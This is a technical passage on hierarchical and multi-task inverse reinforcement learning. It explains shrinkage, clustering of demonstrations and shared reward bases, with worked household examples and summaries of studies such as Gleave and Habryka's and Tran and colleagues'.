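| True $\tau^2$ | $B$ | Estimate if $y=-1$ | No pooling | Complete pooling | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | −4.2 | 4 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −3.0 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 16 | 0.2 | −1.8 | 4 | 16 | 3.2 |

When households barely differ, giving them all the same weight (complete pooling) is almost as good as partial pooling. The single reward for 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers could therefore be a reasonable approximation if the drivers also differ little. When households differ a lot, complete pooling is by far the worst choice, and partial pooling gains little over using each household's own data.

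These are averages, and pooling can make the estimate for an unusual household less accurate. If the household's true weight is a distance $d$ from the mean, its expected squared error in the first row of the table is $0.64d^2+0.16$. This exceeds 4, the error from using its own data alone, once $d$ is above about 2.4. If the weights are normal with variance 1, only about 1.4% of households are that far from the mean. For a home full of plastic vases with a true weight of $-1$, the expected squared error with pooling is 10.4.

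### Full Bayes and empirical Bayes

In practice, $\mu$ and $\tau^2$ must be estimated from the same households' readings. The average reading estimates $\mu$. The readings vary both because households differ and because each contains an error, so their variance is $\sigma^2+\tau^2$. If that variance is 5 and the error variance $\sigma^2$ is known to be 4, subtraction gives $\tau^2=1$.

Empirical Bayes puts such estimates into the shrinkage formula as if they were certain. Full Bayes, also called hierarchical Bayes, keeps a posterior over $\mu$ and $\tau^2$ and averages the household's estimate over that posterior.

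The two approaches differ most when there are few tasks. Suppose $\tau^2$ is known to be 1 but nothing is known about $\mu$ in advance. With $n$ households, the full Bayesian variance for one household's weight is

$$(1-B)\sigma^2+B^2\,\frac{\sigma^2+\tau^2}{n}=0.8+\frac{3.2}{n}.$$

When uncertainty about the population mean is included, the posterior variance of a household's reward is 4 with one household, the same as the variance of that household's own reading, because there is no other data to pool. It falls to 1.44 with five households and 0.96 with twenty. Empirical Bayes treats the estimated mean as exact and gives 0.8 in every case, so a robot that uses it will be overconfident in its first few homes.

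The between-task variance is even harder to estimate. With five households and the same true variances, the readings have a sample variance below 4 about 47% of the time. The subtraction then gives a negative number, which the usual method replaces with zero, so the system treats all households as identical. With twenty households this still happens about 29% of the time. Full Bayes avoids this abrupt conclusion, but with a handful of tasks its answer depends heavily on the hyperprior on $\tau^2$.

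### Drawing rewards and policies together

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, brought the hierarchical model to IRL by extending it from preferences to sequences of actions. The tasks could be one expert pursuing different goals, or different experts with their own preferences about the same goal. The earliest multi-task estimation of people's utilities that Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf knew of was by Birlutiu, Groot and Heskes (2009), who used a hierarchical Bayesian model for preferences.

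They put a hyperprior on the joint distribution of rewards and policies, because a demonstration depends on both what someone wants and how well they pursue it. Their first version, the reward-policy prior, draws a reward for each task and then a policy conditional on that reward. The reward assigns each state a non-negative number, and these numbers sum to one. The policy follows the exponential choice rule, with a skill parameter $c$ that can differ between tasks. Fixing the total reward helps to separate reward from skill, since otherwise doubling every reward would have the same effect on behaviour as doubling $c$. It also excludes a reward of zero everywhere, but still allows an equal reward in every state, which explains any behaviour just as well.

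Their simplest algorithm for this model estimates the posterior by Monte Carlo, that is, by random sampling:

1. Draw a shared prior from the hyperprior.
2. For each task, draw a reward and a skill level, and compute the resulting policy.
3. Compute the probability of each task's demonstration under its policy, and multiply these probabilities together.
4. Repeat many times and weight each draw by its product from step 3. The weighted average of a task's sampled rewards is the estimate for that task.

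The draws don't depend on the demonstrations, so most are wasted. If one draw in ten explains any given task reasonably well, only one in $10^{20}$ will explain all of twenty tasks. A Metropolis-Hastings sampler, which moves step by step between candidates and favours those that fit better, did slightly better in their comparison.

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf found the exponential choice rule "rather awkward and hard to justify", and their second version, the policy-optimality prior, doesn't use it. It starts with a prior over policies and updates it on the demonstrations to get a posterior over the person's policy. It then assumes a distribution for $\varepsilon$, the most that policy might fall short of the best one. For each value of $\varepsilon$, only rewards under which the policy's shortfall is below $\varepsilon$ remain possible, with probabilities proportional to their prior weights.

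Suppose someone always takes a detour that costs 1 to avoid a vase, and there are three equally weighted candidate rewards. If breaking the vase costs 5, the detour is the best choice and the shortfall is 0. If the vase doesn't matter, the shortfall is 1. If breaking it is worth $+3$, the shortfall is 4. Let $\varepsilon$ have an exponential distribution with mean 1:

| Range of $\varepsilon$ | Probability | Candidates still in play |
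|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.632 | breaking costs 5 |
| 1 to 4 | 0.350 | breaking costs 5; vase doesn't matter |
| above 4 | 0.018 | all three |

Sharing each row's probability equally among its candidates gives posteriors of about 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01. With many sampled policies, the algorithm does this for each one and averages the results.

For a finite set of rewards between 0 and 1, they proved that the expected error in the estimated values after $K$ sampled policies is at most

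$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt K}\left(2+\tfrac12\sqrt{\ln K}\right),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma=0.95$ and ten thousand samples, this is about 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 20. The bound covers only the error due to sampling and would hold just as well if the hyperprior were badly wrong.

The first experiments used the Chain, a benchmark with a few states in a row, and spread a total of ten demonstrations over one, two, five or ten tasks. The advantage of the reward-policy prior over imitating the demonstrator grew with the number of tasks. Part of that growth may come from imitation getting worse, because the imitator has fewer demonstrations to copy in each task. In single-task tests with longer demonstrations, the policy-optimality version was consistently better than imitation, while the Monte Carlo sampler for the reward-policy prior converged slowly.

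The second set of experiments tests the shared prior more cleanly, using randomly generated decision processes with rewards drawn from a hierarchical model. The learner saw one 50-step demonstration per task. With 20 tasks, a model that assumed a single reward for all the demonstrations already led to better policies than the demonstrators' own, and the hierarchical model did clearly better still. With more tasks, the hierarchical model improved, while the single-reward model slowly got worse because each new task was further evidence that its assumption was false. But the tasks came from the same kind of hierarchy that the learner assumed, so the experiment shows that the inference works when the assumptions hold. It does not test whether real people's rewards follow such a distribution.

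*Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) takes a similar policy-based approach. It infers how much agents care about each other's rewards from the demonstrations of several groups. Its main method first finds a posterior over policies, then averages over it to get a posterior over rewards. It uses the posterior's gradient to guide sampling, which is far more efficient per sample than random guessing.

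### Shrinking towards a baseline

A cheaper approach is to look for the single most probable set of rewards instead of a whole posterior. Li and Burdick (2017), in *Meta Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Maximum Reward Sharing for Human Motion Analysis*, assume that each demonstrator has a baseline reward $r_b$ for every state and changes it as little as possible to suit a task. Their algorithm fits the baseline and all the task rewards together by minimising

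$$\sum_i\Big[L_i(D_i,r_i)+L(r_i,r_b)\Big].$$

The first term is small when reward $r_i$ explains the demonstrations of task $i$, and the second is small when $r_i$ stays close to the baseline. Amin and colleagues' method required the task-specific part of the reward to be known, whereas this one assumes that it is small.

The second term can measure closeness in different ways, and Li and Burdick compared four of them. They simulated routes over hilly terrain in ten random worlds, where the cost of each patch of ground was the same in every task but the destination changed. Sharing a baseline made the learned rewards significantly more accurate, and the Huber loss gave the best results on average. This loss grows with the square of small differences but only linearly for large ones. A difference of 10 costs 9.5, while half the square would be 50. It probably suits this problem because a task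 changes the reward a lot at the destination and hardly at all elsewhere. A normal prior corresponds to the squared penalty, so it would pull the destination's reward strongly towards the baseline. (A penalty based on entropy did very badly.)

They also applied the method to rehabilitation sessions for spinal cord injuries. A force sensor under the seated patient recorded how the centre of pressure moved when a physician asked for movements in various directions. The correlation between the learned reward and an ideal reward for the requested movement ranged from about $-0.39$ to 0.50. These correlations are low, and it is unclear whether the method failed or the patients could not move as asked.

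Gleave and Habryka (2018), in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the squared penalty directly. For each task they maximise

$$\sum_j\log P\big(\xi_i^{(j)}\mid w_i\big)-\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert w_i-\bar w\rVert^2,$$

where $\xi_i^{(j)}$ is the $j$-th trajectory of task $i$ and $\bar w$ is the mean of the current weight estimates for all tasks. The penalty is the logarithm of a normal prior with variance $\tau^2=1/\lambda$, up to a constant. With a single normal reading $y$, the maximum is exactly the shrinkage estimate, with $B=\lambda\sigma^2/(1+\lambda\sigma^2)$. The method is therefore close to empirical Bayes, except that it learns only the mean from the data and the researcher has to choose the variance.

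The experiment used a 9-by-9 grid whose squares contained dirt, grass, lava, gold or silver. Reward A is positive for silver and neutral for gold, reward B is the reverse, and reward A+B is positive for both. All three give the same weights to dirt, grass and lava. The learner received 1,000 trajectories for each of two rewards and between 1 and 100 for the third. It had no information about which material each square held, so it had to learn a separate reward value for each square.

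One baseline, single-task IRL, does no pooling. It needed 50 or more trajectories to find a good policy even in the best of five runs, and after 100 some runs still had a negative total reward. The other baseline, joint training, pools completely by fitting one reward to all the trajectories. It did well on A+B, where a policy for A or B is already nearly optimal, but its total reward was never positive on A or B. With the penalty, the learner found a near-optimal policy in all five runs after two trajectories, and in the best case after one. It did need those trajectories, since every method failed on A and B without any from the target task.

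The result depended on the strength of the penalty, $\lambda$. Gleave and Habryka tried values of 0.01, 0.1 and 1. With few trajectories, the results varied widely between runs at $\lambda=0.01$, as expected with little shrinkage. They also varied widely at $\lambda=1$, perhaps because the estimate then depended too much on which trajectories the learner had seen in the other tasks. The results at $\lambda=0.1$ had the highest average and the least variation. All three settings were near-optimal after 20 trajectories.

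A single $\lambda$ also describes these tasks poorly. The reward for lava is the same in every task but the reward for gold differs, so the between-task variance should be zero for lava squares and large for gold ones. A penalty strong enough to carry the lava reward across tasks also pulls the gold reward towards the average. Separate variances would solve this, but three tasks are too few to estimate them.

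The comparison was somewhat favourable to the method, because Gleave and Habryka picked the middle $\lambda$ from the same experiments in which they then compared it with the baselines. The demonstrators were also simulated and followed the choice model that the learner assumed. Still, the gap between two trajectories and fifty is large, and the strongest and weakest penalties also beat single-task IRL once there were 20 trajectories. (For neural reward networks, where a small change in some parameters can change the reward drastically, they replaced the penalty with meta-learning.)

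### Designed rewards in place of demonstrations

Nothing in the hierarchical model requires the evidence to be a demonstration. Suppose that the designer for household $i$ writes a reward with weights $\tilde w_i$ while testing it in environment $M_i$. In symbols, the likelihood that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed for one such reward is

$$P(\tilde w_i\mid w_i,M_i)\;\propto\;\exp\!\big(\beta\,w_i\cdot\tilde\phi_i\big).$$

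Here $\tilde\phi_i$ lists the average feature totals of a robot that follows the designed reward in $M_i$, and $\beta$ expresses how good the designer is at writing rewards. A hierarchical version would replace $P(D_i\mid w_i)$ with this likelihood and keep the shared prior and hyperprior. When a designed reward is approximated by demonstrations, it counts as $\beta$ demonstrations, so a better designer means a smaller $\sigma^2$ and less shrinkage. If a designer tested only in empty rooms, the estimate of the vase weight would come from the rewards that designers wrote for other households.

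No published study seems to have fitted such a model. The nearest is by Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*. They let a person write a separate reward for each training environment, which is easier than writing one that works everywhere, and then combined the results:

$$P(w\mid\tilde w_1,\dots,\tilde w_n)\;\propto\;P(w)\prod_i P(\tilde w_i\mid w,M_i).$$

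All the environments share the same weights $w$, so this is complete pooling. In user studies with a grid world and a robot arm, designing a separate reward for each environment took people 51% less time on average than designing one reward for all of them together. It also led to 70% lower regret, the shortfall from the best possible behaviour, in new environments. In the grid-world study, though, Ratner and colleagues showed participants the path produced by a fixed true reward and asked them to write a reward that would reproduce it, so the assumption of one common reward was true by construction.

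When designed rewards conflict, complete pooling must treat the conflict as error. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, describe a traveller who asks for the shortest flight but usually books the cheapest. Multiplying the two likelihoods works badly here because every candidate reward fits one of the sources poorly. Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, instead spreads probability over rewards that lead to behaviour between the two extremes. Despite its name, it assumes one true reward and doesn't learn a prior from a population of tasks. A hierarchical model could also explain the conflict as a difference between tasks, with the traveller wanting speed on business trips and low prices on holiday. Two rewards are too few to distinguish such a difference from a designer's mistake, though twenty might be enough.

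Computation is probably one obstacle. Normalising the likelihood of a designed reward requires solving a planning problem for every other reward the designer could have written. Ratner and colleagues already had to approximate this normalisation for one set of weights, and a hierarchical model would need it for many candidate values of every task's weights.

### Larger problems

The computation required has limited hierarchical IRL from the start. Each new candidate reward requires planning, and the number of candidates grows with the number of tasks. Gleave and Habryka considered inference in Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's model intractable even for moderately large problems.

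Sampling is still slow. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (Katupilla and Lakshminath, 2026) presents a sampler that sorts demonstrations into an unknown number of reward types. The main test had only 100 states and 20 trajectories but took 134 seconds. Spreading a shorter run over eight processors made it 4.8 times faster, but sorting accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Each processor adjusted its own copy of the rewards slightly, and when the program merged the results, it counted these copies as different types. The researchers think updating all the rewards in one place would fix this.

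Other recent methods do not compute the full posterior. In *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026) assume that every task's policy is a mixture of the same few basic patterns, in proportions that vary by task. They solve one computationally demanding planning problem per pattern instead of one per task. Running time grew roughly as $N^{0.21}$ for $N$ tasks, so doubling the number of tasks added about 16%, and with 128 tasks the method was up to 13 times faster than fitting each task separately. Other tasks can also fill gaps in a task's demonstrations, much as with the empty room. The penalty on large mixing coefficients acts like a normal prior centred on zero, but the method returns only a best estimate for each task, not a distribution over what the next task might be.

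In robotics, *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) addresses the same shortage of data per person. Each user labels only a few segments of robot behaviour, and the labels are noisy, so a separate reward model for each user would be very unstable. The method instead learns one representation of states and actions from all users' unlabelled trajectories, freezes it, and uses the labels to fit a small reward function for each group of similar users. The representation is therefore completely pooled across users, while the reward functions are completely pooled within groups but not between them.

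## Clusters of rewards and shared reward bases

The normal prior behind partial pooling has one centre and pulls every task towards it. Suppose half of all households own porcelain vases and put a weight of $-9$ on breaking one, while the other half own plastic vases and put the weight at $-1$. The mean is $-5$ and the between-task variance is 16, but no household has a weight anywhere near $-5$. If a new household's demonstrations give a reading of $-7$ with error variance 4, the shrinkage weight is 0.2 and the pooled estimate is $-6.6$, which is wrong for either kind of home. A prior with two peaks compares how well each peak explains the reading:

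$$\frac{\exp\big(-(-7+9)^2/8\big)}{\exp\big(-(-7+1)^2/8\big)}=e^4\approx 55.$$

The odds are 55 to 1 for porcelain, and the estimate is $-8.9$, further from the overall mean than the reading itself.

Tasks can also differ smoothly, but only in a few ways. A household that is careful with vases is probably careful with glasses and lamps too, so one number for carefulness might predict how it behaves in rooms where nobody has observed it. A normal prior with a single variance treats the weights as independent, so it can't represent this link. A prior with a full table of covariances could, but for a reward over 1,000 states the table has about 500,000 entries, far too many to estimate from a few dozen tasks. A shared reward basis represents the link with a handful of functions.

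### Sorting demonstrations by intention

Clustering is useful when nobody has labelled the demonstrations. The same driver may be going to the shops in no hurry one day and rushing to a meeting the next, and a record of the two trips doesn't include the reason for either. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, assume that each trajectory comes from one of at most $K$ intentions, each with its own reward weights $\theta_j$, and that the researcher chooses $K$. They find the groups and the rewards together with expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between two steps. The first computes the probability that trajectory $\xi_i$ belongs to cluster $j$:

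$$z_{ij}=\frac{\rho_j\,P(\xi_i\mid\theta_j)}{\sum_l \rho_l\,P(\xi_i\mid\theta_l)},$$

where $\rho_j$ is the current estimate of the cluster's share of the population. The second sets $\rho_j$ to the average of the $z_{ij}$ and runs IRL once per cluster on all the trajectories, with trajectory $i$ weighted by $z_{ij}$.

In a small example, four households each make five trips past a vase. A detour around the vase reduces reward by 3, so under the exponential choice rule the log-odds of a detour are $-w_v-3$. The initial guesses are $w_v=-4$ for cluster A and $w_v=-2$ for cluster B, with equal shares. A detour is then 73% likely in A and 27% likely in B, so each detour multiplies the odds that a household belongs to A by $e$, and each broken vase divides them by $e$.

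| Household | Detours in five trips | Probability of cluster A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.993 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.953 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.047 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.007 |

In the update, the weighted share of detours is 88% in A and 12% in B, which corresponds to vase weights of $-5.0$ and $-1.0$. The two rewards therefore already differ widely after one round. In the next round, household 2's probability of belonging to A rises to 0.998. Pooling within the cluster also helps household 1. On their own, its five detours in five trips give no finite maximum-likelihood weight, because a more negative weight always fits slightly better.

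The clusters share almost no information. When the algorithm updates A's reward, household 4 counts less than 1% as much as household 1. This low weight is right for vases, but it applies to every other feature too. All four households presumably want the robot not to fall down the stairs, yet each cluster has to learn this from its own members. In Gleave and Habryka's grid, three separate clusters would each have had to learn the common reward for lava.

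The IRL step can also infer intentions the demonstrator didn't have. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues give the example of a single path across a 5-by-5 grid with puddles. The path is one of many shortest routes, and it misses the puddles. The fitted reward gives puddles a lower value than dry ground, because an agent that is avoiding puddles is more likely to take that exact path. This inference may well be correct, but with one short trajectory, the demonstrator could also have missed the puddles by chance.

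When a new trajectory arrives, Babeş-Vroman and colleagues use Bayes' rule to compute the probability of each cluster, average the cluster rewards with those probabilities, and plan with the averaged reward. Suppose a fifth household makes one detour. It belongs to A with probability 0.88, so its merged vase weight is $-4.5$, and more trips would move it towards $-5$ or $-1$. But the merged weight always stays within that range, so a household whose true vase weight is $-15$ can't be assigned a penalty stronger than $-5$, however carefully it behaves.

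### Letting the data choose the number of clusters

In *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (2012), Choi and Kim removed both the fixed number of clusters and the closed range. They use a Dirichlet process, a prior over groupings that always allows another group. Given the clusters of all the other trajectories, a trajectory joins an existing cluster with probability proportional to that cluster's size, or starts a new one with probability proportional to a constant $\alpha$. Each new cluster draws its reward from a base distribution, and they tried both uniform and normal ones.

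With $\alpha=1$, six porcelain households and four plastic ones, the prior for the eleventh household is 55% porcelain, 36% plastic and 9% a new cluster. The household with a weight of $-15$ can now get its own cluster if its behaviour is distinctive enough. The expected number of clusters grows slowly with the data, from about three for ten trajectories to about five for a hundred at $\alpha=1$, so choosing $\alpha$ still involves an assumption about how many clusters there should be.

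The posterior has no closed form, so Choi and Kim sample it with a two-part loop:

1. For each trajectory, propose a cluster from the rule above, and draw a fresh reward if the cluster is new. Accept the move with probability equal to the ratio of the trajectory's likelihood under the proposed reward to its likelihood under the present one, or with certainty if that ratio exceeds one.
2. For each cluster, nudge the reward in the direction that makes it more probable, add some noise, and accept or reject the result in a similar way.

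With the starting rewards in the vase example, the sampler would accept a proposal to move household 2 from A to B about 5% of the time. The sampler never has to solve a complete IRL problem, whereas EM solves several in every iteration. It also converged much faster than EM in the paper's timing test.

Their first experiment used 8-by-8 grids with three hidden reward functions and trajectories of 40 steps. With very few trajectories per reward, neither clustering method did better than learning from each trajectory alone, because there was too little data to tell which trajectories belonged together. With more trajectories, both did better, and the Dirichlet process beat EM whether EM could use three, six or nine clusters.

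In the second experiment, three simulated drivers with different rewards drove on a three-lane road. The table gives the return lost by acting on the learned reward.

| Method | Loss on the original trajectories | Clusters found | Loss on a new trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reward for each trajectory | 0.52 | – | 0.41 |
| EM, up to three clusters | 4.53 | 2.2 | 4.14 |
| EM, up to six clusters | 0.89 | 3.1 | 0.82 |
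| Dirichlet process, normal base | 0.36 | 3.1 | 0.30 |

EM with the correct number of clusters did almost nine times worse than no sharing. On average it found only 2.2 clusters, so it must often have merged two drivers and given them a shared reward that suited neither. Spare clusters helped, probably because a bad random start was then less likely to leave different drivers stuck in the same cluster, but even with six clusters, EM did worse than separate learning. The gain from clustering correctly (0.52 to 0.36) was much smaller than the loss from clustering wrongly. In *LiMIIRL*, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) first cluster the demonstrations by their features, then start EM from the result.

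Both methods give each trajectory a single reward throughout. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions* describes a driver who sets off for lunch by motorway and changes route when an electronic toll comes into effect, and treats this as a switch from one reward to another. A single reward with a weight on money would explain the same trip. Extra clusters can therefore result from a missing feature, and it may be impossible to tell from the trajectories alone whether the reward changed or a feature is missing.

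### Rewards made of shared parts

In a basis model, each task's reward is a weighted sum of $k$ functions that all the tasks share:

$$r_i(s,a)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}W_{ij}\,\phi_j(s,a).$$

If the functions are known features, this is the ordinary linear reward, but here the system has to learn the functions as well as the weights. A cluster model is the special case in which each task puts a weight of 1 on one function and 0 on the rest. Mixtures allow much more variety for the same number of functions. With bases for "quick" and "gentle", a system can describe someone who is mostly quick and slightly gentle, whereas a cluster model would need a third cluster.

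Sharing basis functions across tasks greatly reduces the number of unknowns. A hundred separate rewards over 1,000 states have 100,000 unknowns. With three shared basis functions, there are 3,000 unknowns for the functions and 300 for the weights, and data from every task help to estimate the functions.

*Lifelong Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mendez, Shivkumar and Eaton, 2018) applies the idea to tasks that arrive one after another. A robot that learned each task in isolation would need a great many demonstrations from the user, so the method builds rewards from shared latent components and carries what it learned from earlier tasks into the next one. The tasks can even have different states and actions, as long as the system knows how each environment responds to actions. However, because an old task's reward is a sum of the same components, updating them for task 50 can also change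 the reward for task 3.

### Learning the basis by practice

*Basis for Intentions* (Abdulhai, Jaques and Levine, 2022) avoids the expense of collecting demonstrations for a large set of earlier tasks. Its method, BASIS, first trains an agent in a simulator by ordinary reinforcement learning on several tasks with known rewards. It then uses what the agent learned to infer the unknown reward behind a new person's demonstrations.

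It relies on successor features, which are the discounted totals of each feature that an agent can expect to collect from now on. Let $\phi(s,a)$ be the features of one step, $\psi(s,a)$ the successor features and $w$ a task's preference vector. Then

$$r(s,a)=\phi(s,a)\cdot w,\qquad Q(s,a)=\psi(s,a)\cdot w.$$

The second equation follows from the first because a discounted sum of dot products with the same $w$ equals the dot product of the discounted sum with $w$. If going through the vase leads to one arrival and one breakage, its value is $w_g+w_v$, and we can compute its value under new weights without simulating the trip again. This is exact for a fixed policy, but a person with different weights may behave differently afterwards, and then $\psi$ has to change too.

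In the first phase, neural networks learn one $\phi$ and one $\psi$ for all the training tasks, and a separate $w$ for each task. In the second phase, $w$ starts as the average of the training tasks' preference vectors. The system then adjusts $w$ and $\psi$ to make the demonstrated actions likely under the exponential choice rule, while keeping $\psi$ consistent with $\phi$. The basis $\phi$ stays fixed, so the system can only infer rewards that combine the basis functions learned from the training tasks.

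In a fruit-picking grid, each training task rewarded one colour of fruit. The test expert preferred red 80% of the time and orange 20%, a mixture the agent had never trained on. BASIS made its best reward predictions after about 100 demonstrations, and these were more accurate than the other methods' predictions after 1,000. In a highway simulator, BASIS predicted rewards better after one demonstration than the other methods ever did. It kept to the expert's preferred left lane 80% of the time, compared with 60% for IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method.

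BASIS still did not match the expert's behaviour. In the fruit task, the expert earned 40, and BASIS fell 15 short even with 10,000 demonstrations, though this was the smallest gap of any method. Abdulhai and colleagues also tested a version without any pre-training. It equalled or beat all three outside baselines, including one with multi-task pre-training, in the fruit and highway tasks, but did badly in the third domain, driving on a roundabout. So the successor-feature design accounts for part of the benefit, and the basis shared across tasks accounts for the rest.

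Learning by practice also changes where the prior comes from. A designer writes the training rewards, so the basis covers what the designer thought people might want. Abdulhai and colleagues note that the method is limited because someone has to design training tasks that are relevant to the demonstrations.

### A basis for policies instead of rewards

Tran and colleagues put the shared structure on people's choices instead of their rewards. They start from logits, the log-odds of each action against a fixed reference action $a_0$, and assume that

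$$\log\frac{\pi_i(a\mid s)}{\pi_i(a_0\mid s)}=\sum_{j=1}^{k}W_{ij}\,\phi_j(s,a).$$

The matrix of these log-odds, with one row per task and one column per state-action pair, has rank at most $k$. Low-rank reward models for users of language models assume the same structure for the rewards.

The reason for choosing logits is that the route from policy to reward is much simpler than the route back. For a demonstrator who follows the exponential choice rule, the value of an action is its reward plus the discounted value of what follows, $Q=r+\gamma PV$, and the log-probability of choosing it is $\log\pi=Q-V$. Here $V(s)$ is the value of state $s$, and $PV$ is the expected value of the next state. Substituting one equation into the other gives

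$$r=\log\pi+V-\gamma PV.$$

Any function $V$ yields a reward that explains the policy, which is the familiar ambiguity of IRL. Tran and colleagues remove it by assuming that, in every state, the rewards of the available actions have a known average that is the same for all tasks (zero in the experiments). Averaging the equation over actions then leaves a linear system for $V$ with $\log\pi$ on one side. So $V$ is an affine function of $\log\pi$ (linear plus a constant), and therefore so is $r$.

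Computing a policy from a reward requires planning ahead, which is not linear, so four reward features can produce log-policies of rank higher than four. Tran and colleagues describe their low-rank assumption as an approximation that linear rewards do not guarantee. Its advantage is that it can be checked against observed choices. When they varied $k$ in simulations with four reward features, accuracy levelled off at $k=4$ on a recommendation task but kept improving past $k=4$ on two tasks with richer observations. Setting $k$ too low degraded the results gradually.

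The assumption about average rewards is harder to check because every $V$ fits the original behaviour equally well. If the assumption is false, the learned reward can reproduce what people did but mispredict what they will do after the environment changes.

The algorithm has two stages:

1. Fit the weights $W$ and the basis functions $\phi_j$ together, so that the recorded choices of all the tasks become as likely as possible, with a penalty on large values.
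2. Convert each basis function into a basis reward by solving a regression problem on the recorded transitions, then add up the basis rewards for each task with the weights from stage 1.

Stage 2 takes nearly all the time, and it runs $k$ times regardless of the number of tasks, so running time grew only as $N^{0.21}$. A new task needs $k$ new weights but no new planning.

A log-probability equals the logit minus a term that makes the probabilities sum to one. That term is not linear in the weights, and including it would require a separate solution for every task, so the program in stage 2 leaves it out. The theorem covers the exact method, but the main experiments all use this shortcut. In a direct comparison, five of twelve results favoured the exact method, five favoured the shortcut and two showed no difference, so the omission seems harmless in the three simulated environments tested.

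### Filling in a room that nobody observed

Suppose robots in four households move past breakable things in a hallway and a kitchen, and the logit is the log-odds that a robot goes around them. Let $k=1$, so each household has one number for how careful it is and each room has one number for how much care it requires.

| Household | Hallway | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.5 | not observed |
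| 4 | 2 | not observed |

Both households observed in the kitchen have twice the logit there. The model therefore gives household 3 a kitchen logit of 1, which means it goes round 73% of the time. As with the empty room, the other households' demonstrations supply the information missing from household 3's own.

The model predicts a kitchen logit of 4 for household 4, or 98% careful. But if the household keeps an heirloom in the hallway and old jam jars in the kitchen, its true kitchen logit could be $-1$, in which case it would go straight through 73% of the time. This pattern lies outside the basis, since no single measure of carefulness produces both 2 and $-1$. The model still fits every observation in the table perfectly, and more data from the same cells would only make the wrong prediction more certain. Observing household 4 in the kitchen would force a rank-one model to fit a compromise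 value for the kitchen, which would also shift household 3's estimate.

A second basis function, say for sentimental value, could represent household 4, but it would not be enough by itself. Many combinations of carefulness and sentiment could produce the logit of 2 in the hallway, so we must also observe household 4 in another room where the two have different effects. We also need kitchen data from households that differ in both respects to determine the kitchen's two numbers.

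Tran and colleagues turn this into a general coverage condition. Each task has a position $u_i$ in the space of latent directions, and the tasks that visit a state must together span that space. For each state $s$ they form the matrix

$$G(s)=\sum_i d_{i,s}\,u_iu_i^{\top},$$

where $d_{i,s}$ is the share of all observations that come from task $i$ in state $s$. An eigenvalue of zero means that the model could be badly wrong in the corresponding direction without any recorded choice becoming less likely. A million visits by households with identical tastes leave $k-1$ eigenvalues at zero. Theorists who study shared representations call similar requirements task diversity. The condition is necessary at every state, and each task must also visit states that distinguish the latent directions.

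Their theorem summarises coverage in one number, $c_0$, and bounds the error in the logits by a quantity of order

$$\frac{1}{c_0}\sqrt{\frac{k\,\nu\log\big((N+SA)/\delta\big)}{n}}$$

for large $n$. Here $n$ is the number of observations, $S$ and $A$ count states and actions, $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure, and $\nu$ is larger when observations pile up on one task or state. Halving the error takes four times as much data. The theorem permits missing cells, but they weaken the guarantee. In Tran and colleagues' smallest example, with two tasks, two states and one cell empty, they can guarantee only that $c_0$ is at least $1/76$. If observations were spread evenly over all four cells, $c_0$ would be $1/4$.

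They also tested whether direction matters separately from quantity. In selected states, they deleted increasing numbers of observations from the tasks that contributed most to one latent direction. In control states, they deleted the same number without regard to direction, and in a third group of states they deleted nothing. After refitting, the error in the targeted direction grew steadily with the number of deletions. Nearly all the extra error relative to the control states was in that direction.

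### Accuracy in unvisited states

The main experiments simulate highway driving, collecting coloured objects in a grid of four rooms, and a recommendation service whose users tire of a topic after enough clicks. Every true reward is a weighted sum of four features that the learning methods are not given. The table gives the correlation between learned and true rewards in states that are missing from a task's data but appear in other tasks' data, with 128 tasks and 500 recorded decisions per task.

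| Method | Highway | Four rooms | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared basis | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Four clusters | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Each task alone | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.18 |

Sharing helped most for recommendations, where fatigue keeps each user in a narrow part of the state space. It also helped a lot when data were scarce. With 100 decisions per task on the highway, learning each task alone gave a correlation of $-0.10$, while the shared basis reached 0.84. In the same setting, clusters reached 0.82 with 128 tasks but only 0.30 with eight, when each cluster had few members to learn from.

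The simulated population favours the basis model over clusters because its people differ by degrees along four dimensions, as that model assumes. A population with a few sharply distinct types might favour clusters. In smaller experiments with five to eight tasks, using more clusters didn't close the gap with the basis model, even when Tran and colleagues picked the best number for each environment after seeing the results.

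Better rewards also helped when the environment changed. In the recommendation simulation, Tran and colleagues made each user's favourite topic appear less often, which pushed the user into unfamiliar states. For every additional 10% of time spent in such states, policies using separately learned rewards lost about 17 percentage points of the best possible return, while those using the shared basis showed no clear decline. They ran this test only in this environment because ordinary behaviour in the other two had already revealed everything relevant to the reward.

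Tran and colleagues ran these experiments only on simulated people and leave validation on real behaviour for later. Unlike the clustering algorithms, their method also requires each decision to be labelled with its task.

Tran and colleagues tested the basis as a prior for new tasks by learning it from a first group of tasks, freezing it, and fitting only the $k$ weights for each new task. Enlarging the first group from 8 tasks to 128 raised the new tasks' correlation in unvisited states by about 0.15, but lowered it by about 0.25 for the cluster method. They advise choosing a first group whose tasks have plenty of data and together span the basis. A frozen basis cannot acquire a direction that the first group lacked, so a new task like that of the household with the heirloom would get the nearest combination of the existing directions.

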